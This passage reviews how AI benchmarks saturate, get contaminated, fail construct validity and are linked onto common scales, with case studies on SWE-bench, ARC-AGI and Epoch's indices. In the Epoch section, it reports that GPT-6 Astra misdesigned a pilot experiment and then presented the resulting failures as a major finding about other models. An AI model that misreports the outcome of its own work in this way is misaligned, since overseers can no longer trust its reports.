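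Some of those tests rejected correct solutions. In 2024 OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores rose quickly at first, then more slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. In February 2026, OpenAI asked in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or the benchmark.

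At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description did not mention, so a working solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description did not specify. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests covered three bugs that the original programmer had fixed together.

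These percentages imply about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated the error rate at 5–10% and called it "relatively low". Its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

Contamination let models pass some of the faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, although the task description did not, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorised. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one task and its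 human-written fix when given little more than the task's ID. OpenAI published examples rather than the share of tasks each model had memorised, so the evidence shows contamination in models from different companies but not how much it raised their scores.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and it stopped reporting them. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after judging about 30% of that benchmark's tasks broken too, and did not name another. In one case reported by The Decoder, the task description specified a single space but the hidden test required two. Both benchmarks took their tests from real projects, whose programmers had written them to check one particular fix rather than every possible solution.

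### What pass/fail marks hide

Faulty tests also accept incorrect solutions. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks for AI agents. On SWE-bench Verified, they used stricter tests by other researchers, which rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. Neighbouring agents in the top ten were never more than 1.4 points apart, and their order was mostly noise. Correcting the errors reversed eight of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had different scores, but so did deleting the same share of passes at random.

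Dong and colleagues also found that the top ten agents had between them solved 91% of the tasks. Given OpenAI's count of faulty tasks, these agents must have passed at least 35 of the faulty ones, whether through luck, a good guess or contamination.

Even a faultless pass/fail test gives no extra credit for work far above the pass mark. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming-contest problems in which a better solution earns a higher score. Its official scores divide the ten best models into three statistically distinct groups. Dong and colleagues re-scored the same runs as passes or failures, using the median human contestant as the pass mark. Five models then passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten were statistically indistinguishable.

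The obvious remedy is a higher pass mark. Dong and colleagues tried it on models released after 2025 and on earlier ones:

| How a model earns credit on ALE-Bench | Distinct groups in the later top ten | Earlier models with zero on every problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the median human's score | 1 | 9% |
| Reaching the contest winner's score | 2 | 89% |
| Graded credit | 3 | 0% |

The higher mark separates today's best models but gives nearly all the earlier ones the same score of zero, so it can't show how far the field has come. Graded credit works for both groups. For a task about making a program faster, the formula is

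$$\text{score} = \frac{\log(\text{agent's speed-up})}{\log(\text{expert's speed-up})}$$

with a minimum of 0, a maximum of 3, and 0 for any program that gives wrong results. Suppose a program takes 8 seconds and an expert cuts this to 2, a fourfold speed-up. An agent that matches the expert scores 1. One that gets the time down to 1 second, an eightfold speed-up, scores log 8 / log 4 = 1.5.

Some tests measure how well a model performs but report only whether it passed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents that work through a command line, one task is to speed up a database query. The test times the result but reports only whether it was fast enough. Dong and colleagues changed 13 tests to print the measurements and ran four models three times on each. Three of the models had tied on passes and failures. On one task, all three passed every time, but Claude Opus 5 made the program 10.9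 times faster, while the other two made it only 1.3 times faster.

This remedy applies only to tasks where something beyond success can be measured. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks qualified, and none of the 30 sampled from SWE-bench Verified did, since a bug is usually either fixed or not. Graded credit also did not help on MLE-bench, a machine learning test whose pass/fail marks still separated the leading systems well.

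### Why weak models can change who comes first

Many benchmarks combine results from several tasks into one ranking. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. One popular method ranks models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins across all tasks.

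Suppose that four models finish in this order on three tasks:

| Place | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | B |
| Second | B | B | C |
| Third | C | C | D |
| Fourth | D | D | A |

If only A and B take part, A wins two comparisons and B wins one, so A ranks first. With C and D included, each model has nine comparisons. A wins three on each of the first two tasks and none on the third, for a total of six. B wins two, two and three, for a total of seven, and ranks first. Neither A nor B has changed, and C and D lose to B on every task. They affect the ranking because they beat A on task 3, so A loses three comparisons there instead of one.

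Zhang and Hardt found the same effect in HELM, a benchmark that compares language models by win rate. They ranked the top 20% of its models alone, then added the weaker ones, and the order of the leaders changed. A different rule for combining the rankings would not fully solve the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that with three or more candidates, no rule based only on rankings can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of votes:

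- If every voter prefers X to Y, X finishes above Y.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how voters rank those two.
- No single voter always decides the outcome.

Averaging scores avoids this problem, since adding a model doesn't change any other model's average. But the ranking by average depends on how widely the scores on each task are spread. Suppose model A gets 90% and model B 60% on a yes-or-no task, and A gets 60% and B 80% on another task. A leads by 75% to 70% on average. If coin flips replace the answer key for half the questions in the first task, A's score there falls to 70% and B's to 55%. A is still ahead on that task, but B now leads on average by 67.5% to 65%.

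Across 18 benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt found that the more the model rankings differed between tasks, the more easily such irrelevant changes altered the overall ranking. A benchmark with many different tasks covers more of what people want from a model, but its single ranking is less trustworthy. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) suggest using other rules from voting theory. Arrow's theorem means that any such rule based on rankings will still lack at least one desirable property. An evaluator who knows how a system will be used can avoid much of the difficulty by weighting the tasks for that use.

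Unequal practice may also be part of the reason that different tasks rank models differently. After Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt fine-tuned their models, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. If that also holds for larger models, equal practice would make overall rankings more stable.

### Real progress or a flawed test?

Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral in itself. It is good news if the test is sound and models have mastered the task. To find out whether both conditions hold, evaluators can examine the remaining mistakes, try new questions and compare the scores with an outside standard.

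METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of software used in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by AI and 47 written by people, without telling them which were which. The projects had accepted all 47 human-written changes years earlier, but the maintainers approved only 68% of them, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

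Approval rates nevertheless rose between the oldest and newest of the five models, which came out between mid-2024 and late 2025. Much of the benchmark's early rise therefore reflected real improvement, though the scores exaggerated how much of the models' work was ready to use. The evidence that approval rose more slowly than the benchmark score is weaker. METR also cautions that the models had one attempt each, whereas human programmers can usually revise their work after a review.

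Part of the rise from 8% to 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam has causes other than improved ability. The later model had tools, and it may have seen the questions in training because they are public. The starting score was also artificially low because, as Wohnig and colleagues point out, the organisers kept only questions that a chosen set of models had failed. But questions that several different models fail are usually hard for another model of similar ability, so this selection is unlikely to explain most of the 66-point rise.

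FrontierMath provides better evidence of progress because most of its problems are unpublished, so models are less likely to have memorised the answers. A score of 94% suggests that the best models can solve most problems of this kind. It also means that evaluators need a different test to find out which of those models is best at mathematics.

### Can better tests last longer?

Private tests protect against contamination, but they can't prevent saturation, because real improvement raises scores too. Outsiders also have to trust the test's owner, since they can't check the questions for errors or bias, and Wohnig and colleagues note that access depends on the owner's goodwill. The questions can still leak to a model's developer, because an evaluator who tests the model through the developer's servers has to send them there.

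Another approach is to replace the questions regularly, as LiveBench, a collection of tests for language models, does every month. Wohnig and colleagues propose retiring a fixed share of the questions after every round and publishing them so that others can check their quality. Regular replacement gives questions less time to leak, but someone has to keep writing good ones, and a lower score may mean only that the new questions are harder. Frequent changes of benchmark have already made progress difficult to follow. Dong and colleagues examined 57 reports on leading models from seven companies and found that only a third of the agent results could be compared with those for the same company's previous model.

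Computers can easily generate new questions, for example by changing the names and numbers in an arithmetic problem. This stops a model from relying on a memorised answer, but a model that has learned the pattern can still solve the new version. In the study of 60 benchmarks, those built from templates were not significantly more or less saturated than the rest.

Adversarial collection makes a test harder by selecting questions that current models get wrong. Dynabench, for example, asked people to write questions that would fool a model. This selection biases the test against the models used for it. Suppose models A and B each answer half of all possible questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the test contains only questions that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B about 50%, although they are equally good. The test can still compare models that were not used to select the questions.

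FrontierCode changes the standard of success instead. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) presented it as a test of whether a project's maintainer would accept an AI system's change. In version 1.1, hidden tests check the code, and a list of criteria written by maintainers covers its correctness, its style, the project's conventions and whether it breaks anything else (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*). Cognition, the coding company that makes the benchmark, released version 2.0 in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison the following month, at 49.1%.

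This standard is closer to what software projects need, and it addresses the gap that METR found between passing tests and acceptable work. But METR's maintainers approved only about two-thirds of changes that their own projects had once accepted, so whether a maintainer would accept a change does not always have one right answer. Written criteria make grading more consistent, but they also give developers a fixed target. One of the two task sets in version 1.1 also has only 100 tasks, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points, which is too wide to separate models as close together as the leaders on SWE-bench Verified.

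## Do benchmarks measure abilities or only the tasks they contain?

A benchmark can mislead people about what a result means even if its questions are sound, its answer key is secret and scores are well short of the maximum. A model that correctly answers 95% of a set of school arithmetic problems can evidently solve most problems of that sort. Its developer may go further and say that the model is good at "mathematical reasoning". Whether the score supports that wider claim depends on the test's construct validity.

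### Construct validity

Psychologists worked out the idea in the 1950s because they wanted to test for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality traits. They call such a property a construct. As Bean, Kearns and colleagues explain in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), several kinds of evidence can show that a test measures its construct:

- Content validity: the questions cover every important part of the construct.
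- Ecological validity: the test resembles the situations people care about.
- Predictive validity: scores predict later performance.
- Convergent validity: scores agree with those from other tests of the same construct.
- Discriminant validity: scores agree less with those from tests of different constructs.

Agreement between tests is weak evidence that they measure the same ability unless they also have discriminant validity, meaning that they correlate less with tests of other abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the example of MATH, FrontierMath and AIME, three tests of mathematical reasoning. If they measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the others. Suppose that two maths tests have a correlation of 0.9 across 50 models, but both also have a correlation of 0.9 with a history test. The maths tests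 may then only show which models are larger or better trained overall.

To find out how often benchmark builders deal with such problems, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A language model and then 29 experts screened those that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. The experts reviewed the remaining 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

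About 22% of these papers did not define the property they set out to measure. Of those that did, 47.8% used a contested definition, which is common for properties such as "harmlessness". So only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition of what they measured. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models, and 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

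These percentages are approximate because when two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, as an example. Its creators describe it as useful for probing the "informal reasoning ability" of language models. A model has to understand the text, work out the steps and do the arithmetic, so a wrong answer could come from a failure at any of the three. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of school maths problems, but want more justification for claims about logical reasoning. AIME, an American school maths competition, has a different weakness. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problem setters choose convenient numbers, and a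 good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

### A program that passes IQ tests

In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that took IQ tests. It identified which of several familiar kinds of question it had been given, then ran the routine they had written for that kind. Hernández-Orallo reproduces its scores on 12 tests, which average 96.27, close to the human average of about 100. Sanghi and Dowe stressed that the program was not intelligent.

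The program's average combines scores between 95 and 112.5 on nine of the tests with scores of 59, 60 and 84 on the other three. It probably did worse on those three because they had more of the kinds of questions it had no routine for.

People who are good at one kind of reasoning question tend to be good at others, so a person who scored 110 on one IQ test and 59 on another would surprise a psychologist. This correlation lets psychologists infer a general ability from a few kinds of question. It doesn't hold for Sanghi and Dowe's program, because a routine for continuing a series of numbers doesn't help with analogies. A score that is good evidence of general ability in a person can therefore be almost no evidence of it in a program.

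Developers can train a language model on many questions of the kinds that appear in a test, so a high score may be weak evidence of how well the model answers other kinds. This can happen even though nobody writes a separate routine for each kind of question.

Hernández-Orallo defines a cognitive ability as a property that lets an individual perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. An ability can be necessary for a task without being sufficient, as spatial ability is for driving. The argument for testing abilities is that people expect assistants and household robots to do jobs that nobody specified in advance, and no list of tasks could cover them all. By contrast, a bank that wants a machine to read cheques can measure its error rate on cheques without testing its general ability.

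### Tests made for people and animals

After IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged it to take an IQ test. He proposed two levels. Programmers could see the kinds of question beforehand at the first level but not at the second, and only a computer that passed the second would count as "truly intelligent". Sanghi and Dowe's program had already done well at the first level.

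Keeping the types of question secret defeats a program made of prepared routines, but Hernández-Orallo objects that IQ tests would still be unsuitable for machines. Psychologists could always pick questions that current machines answer badly and replace them when machines improve, as websites do with the puzzles that keep out bots. An IQ score is also relative to other adults, with the average set at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so it has little meaning for a system far above the human range. And researchers have studied the relation between questions and abilities only in people. For instance, people with faster reactions tend to score higher on intelligence tests, but running a program on a faster chip doesn't make it more intelligent.

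Animal psychologists have more experience of testing very different minds. They cannot explain a task to a dolphin, so they reward it for the right response, and they have to design different equipment for a dolphin and a bonobo. This use of rewards resembles reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 contest, adapted such experiments for AI agents searching for food in a simulated arena. One group of tests checked whether an agent would still go after food that had rolled out of sight. An agent could not rely on having read about the task, but these tests cover only basic abilities such as navigation and memory, which are a small part of what people want from a system that drafts contracts.

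### Calculating difficulty

Some researchers have tried to calculate how hard a question is without counting how many people get it wrong. They start from Kolmogorov complexity (*K*), the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A million repetitions of "ab" have a low *K* because a short program can print them, while a million random letters have a high one, since a program can do little better than list them.

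The C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998, applies this idea to series of letters. The series a, d, g, j continues with m, since each step skips two letters. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g, because it alternates between one sequence that runs backwards and another that moves forwards two letters at a time. The second rule takes a longer program to express, so the question counts as harder.

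Nobody can compute *K* in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one would have to know whether each shorter program ever finishes running, and Turing proved that no method can always decide this. The C-test therefore builds on a variant that also counts running time:

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p \text{ prints } x} \left( \text{length}(p) + \log_2 \text{time}(p) \right)$$

A program of 20 bits that runs for 1,024 steps has a total of 20 + 10 = 30. A search for the lowest total can abandon any program once its total exceeds the best found so far, so the search always ends. The C-test's weakness is that it contains only one kind of question, so someone could write a routine for letter series, as Sanghi and Dowe did for their questions.

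Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a far broader measure in 2007. They imagined testing an agent π in every environment μ that a computer could simulate, and adding up the results:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi, \mu)$$

Here *V* is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in the environment. The formula closely resembles the weighted average in the first section, with 2<sup>−*K*</sup> as the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

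With these weights, the no-free-lunch objection that no method is better than any other on average does not hold. Hernández-Orallo explains that the theorems behind it apply only if shuffling the problems would not change their probabilities. If an agent has seen twenty zeros and has to predict the next digit, that assumption makes a zero and a one equally likely, so no strategy can be right more than half the time. But if the sequence ending in a zero takes 5 bits to describe and the sequence ending in a one takes 10, their weights are 1/32 and 1/1,024, and an agent that predicts a zero will be right about 97% of the time.

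The formula cannot establish whether the real world favours simple patterns, as Hernández-Orallo believes, because that is a factual question. How much a good method helps also depends on the kind of problem. Theorists have described methods for learning patterns from data that are optimal under such weights, but in optimisation, the search for the best of many options, the possible gains seem to be very small.

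Legg and Hutter's measure can't be calculated exactly, because *K* cannot be computed and there are infinitely many environments. The weights also heavily favour very simple environments. An agent that gets full marks in only one 3-bit environment scores 0.125, while an agent that gets full marks in only one 5-bit and one 10-bit environment scores about 0.032. *K* also depends on the programming language used to describe the environments, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a suitable choice of language can put very different agents at the top of the scale. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness approximated the measure by using short random programs as environments, and it ranked a few simple learning agents in a sensible order, but nobody uses the measure to compare leading models.

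### Learning new skills efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what the system already knows and how much experience it has had. By this definition, Sanghi and Dowe's program has almost no intelligence, because it acquired none of its skills itself.

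Chollet's test, ARC (now ARC-AGI-1), consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. This requires only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count. Language models improved on many other benchmarks as developers trained them on more text, but they still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 until developers built models that reason at length before answering. This is a sign of discriminant validity, since the test evidently measured something the others did not.

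ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same type. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out the goal itself. Its score depends on how many actions it takes on each level compared with people new to the game. It gets 100% only if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

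The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3's partly private set of games rose from 0.51% at launch to 7.78% in July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol set the record. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score partly to the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. OpenAI enabled one setting that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and another that condensed long conversations so that it could continue. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

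ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. With the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the rest from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
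|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

The choice of harness matters more here than the choice between leading models. The standard harness allows a fairer ranking because it gives every company's model the same conditions. The adapter probably gives a better idea of what a model can do at its best, since a person playing the game would not have to forget all unwritten thoughts after each move.

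Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have risen just as sharply. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest, whose entries had to run offline on limited hardware, with 91.25% on hidden puzzles, up from a winning score of 24.03% a year earlier. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several agents write and test programs that might explain a puzzle, and another agent revises their answers. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than any one component. Unlike Sanghi and Dowe, Frieder did not write a routine for each kind of puzzle, but designing and training the system still took a good deal of human skill.

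The results show that current systems can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles and games. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It is harder to say how intelligent the system is by Chollet's definition, because the score counts actions within a game and ignores earlier experience. The models have trained on far more text than anyone could read, and their training may have included similar puzzles, since ARC Prize publishes some of its games. People also bring a lifetime of experience, and nobody has a good way to compare the two kinds of experience.

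ARC Prize says its tests measure the "residual gap" between current AI and a system that can learn any human skill as efficiently as a person. It does not treat a perfect score as proof that the gap has closed. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can invent new ideas.

### Scales of demand

Another approach keeps the existing benchmarks and analyses what each question requires. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues defined 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover cognitive demands such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it would take a person to answer. These two matter because putting ten easy additions in a single question makes mistakes more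 likely without requiring more mathematical ability.

The team wrote a description and three examples for each level, then had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed closely with those of five people (average correlation 0.86).

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers take the questions on which no other demand is higher and see how success falls as the demand rises. They fit a curve of roughly this form:

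$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(d - a)}}$$

Here *d* is the demand, *k* sets the steepness of the curve and *a* is the ability, which is the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If *k* were 1.5, the model would succeed on about 88% of questions at level 3 and 26% at level 5. It averaged 62% on the questions used. Repeating the hardest questions many times would push the average below 40%, but the estimated ability would stay at 4.3.

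The ratings also show which abilities a benchmark requires and how widely its questions vary in difficulty. A civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also relies heavily on several other abilities, so a wrong answer may have little to do with logic. Three tests of reasoning about time, including TimeQA, cover too narrow a range of difficulty to separate a good model from a slightly better one.

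Zhou and colleagues then tried to predict which questions each of 15 models would get right. They measured how often a predictor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average accuracy for every question. Predictions based on the demand ratings scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

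These predictions are good evidence that the scales measure something that carries over between benchmarks, but they do not show that models have 18 separate abilities. Six of the scales predicted success almost as well as all of them together, and some pairs of scales correlate above 0.8. OpenAI's o1, the model with the highest overall score in the study, often succeeded even at level 5, so evaluators would need many harder questions to measure the models of late 2026.

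### Results outside the test

If a benchmark measures a useful ability, models with high scores should help people achieve more in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Models from mid-2025 had outscored expert virologists on written questions about laboratory work, but help from the models did not significantly affect whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

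One possible reason is that a written question already contains the relevant details, while a novice at a bench has to notice what is going wrong, describe it to the model and carry out the advice by hand. But a trial of this size could also miss a moderate benefit. If the novices formed two equal groups and about half of each group succeeded at a task, the margin of error on the difference between their success rates would be about 16 percentage points.

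Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap in software. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. This could happen even if coding benchmarks do not exaggerate how well models write code, because people also have to decide what to build, review the code and test the product before a release. For example, if coding makes up 36% of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast while the rest takes as long as before, the whole job takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of the original time, which allows 30% more releases.

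Defenders of benchmarks can also reply that such studies are out of date by the time they appear. The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, and its results came out in February 2026. By the end of that year developers had released several new generations of models, so the trial cannot show how much help a novice would get today.

Epoch AI ran a quicker check by giving models tasks its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results by the criteria it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision.

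The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about those models' capabilities. A model rarely has the chance to make this mistake on a benchmark question, because the benchmark's builders have already designed the experiment.

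*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, reached the same conclusion. None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. The delay in publishing field studies therefore cannot fully explain the gap, though 11 tasks from one research group are weak evidence about other workplaces.

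Epoch's average also understates progress, because the researchers removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that job. If it keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average could stay near 65% while models take over more of the work.

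## Can results from different tests be put on one scale?

Most benchmarks become saturated within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Measuring AI progress since 2019 therefore requires comparing models that never took the same tests. Giving every model the same test would not help, because the earliest models would score zero on a test hard enough to separate the newest ones, as happened with the higher pass mark on ALE-Bench.

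*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. Both methods adapt an idea from educational testing.

### Item response theory

Pupils who sit different examination papers still need comparable marks. A common solution is item response theory, which Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes as a family of mathematical models that link a trait nobody can observe to the answers people give. In one widely used version, the chance that a person of ability θ answers a question correctly is

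$$P(\theta) = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. The discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply the chance of success rises near that difficulty, and *c* is the chance of guessing the answer.

Suppose a question has *a* = 1.5, *b* = 3 and *c* = 0.1. For a person of ability 0, *e*<sup>4.5</sup> is about 90, so the chance of a correct answer is 0.1 + 0.9/91, or about 0.11, barely better than guessing. For a person of ability 3, it is 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 0.55. It rises to 0.84 at ability 4 and 0.99 at ability 6. The question therefore helps to separate people of ability 3 from people of ability 4, but not 6 from 7, since people at both of those levels nearly always get it right. Almost all the questions on a saturated benchmark are similarly too easy to separate the best models.

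Test designers must choose where to put their questions on the scale. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains the trade-off for a test of 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test measures small differences precisely, but only within a narrow range of ability. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers more of the range but has fewer questions at each level, so its results are noisier.

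Analysts don't know the abilities or difficulties in advance, so they choose the values that make the recorded answers most probable, much as Arena does with its ratings. If the mathematical model fits perfectly, a person's estimated ability will be the same whichever questions they answered, apart from sampling error. This property, called invariance in the manual for the statistics program Stata, lets analysts put people who took different tests on one scale.

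### Linking benchmarks through shared models

Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark like a single question, and a model's percentage score like its chance of success:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

*C*<sub>*m*</sub> is the capability of model *m*, *D*<sub>*b*</sub> is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α<sub>*b*</sub> is the benchmark's discrimination. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it.

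An invented example with three models shows how the links work. Both tests have a discrimination of 1:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not taken |
| Model B | 88% | 12% |
| Model C | not taken | 50% |

If we set the old test's difficulty at 0, A's capability is also 0. B's 88% on the old test corresponds to a capability of 2. Since B gets only 12% on the new test, that test must have a difficulty of 4, so C has a capability of 4. The formula then predicts that C would score 98% on the old test and A 2% on the new one. The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B, so if B had seen the old test's questions in training, the estimated gap between A and C would be wrong.

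With real data, many models link the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, and left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, at 0 and its discrimination at 1. On the resulting scale, the first version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

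Epoch AI applies the method to new results as they appear and publishes them as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index draws on 41 benchmarks and uses larger numbers. GPT-5 nano has an index of about 139 and GPT-5 mini about 142. Because these numbers mean little by themselves, Epoch also shows the expected score on each benchmark for a model with a given index. On a private set of FrontierMath problems, GPT-5 nano scored 8% and GPT-5 mini scored 19%.

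Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A separate analysis put the pace at 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. This is only moderate evidence of an acceleration, because when the team simulated steady progress, its method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Progress may have sped up again since then. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's assessment inside Anthropic found progress on the index since October 2025 to be roughly twice as fast as before.

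### Is one number enough?

The index assumes that a single number can describe everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not strictly true but defend it as the simplest assumption to try first. The assumption works fairly well. On average, the fitted numbers account for 81% of the variation in results on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

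The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Greg Burnham of Epoch analysed much the same data and found a second factor, strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, and named it "Claudiness". Two models with the same index may therefore suit different jobs.

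A specialised model's position also depends on which benchmarks are included. Splitting a coding benchmark into two similar halves would make coding count twice as much, even though no model had answered a new question. The formula doesn't allow for guessing, so it will misjudge weak models on multiple-choice tests, where guessing among four options scores 25%. Ho and colleagues also think their difficulty estimates are too high for the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well.

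A harder problem is that a unit of capability, unlike a degree Celsius, may not represent the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can show which model is better but not by how much. The logistic curve does give the units a definite size, but researchers chose that curve for convenience. If they stretched the upper part of the scale and changed the curve to match, the new scale would predict the same scores but show faster recent progress. A finding that capabilities are rising at a constant rate therefore depends partly on the choice of curve.

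### How METR measures a time horizon

METR avoids abstract units by using human working time. It introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the measurement has four steps:

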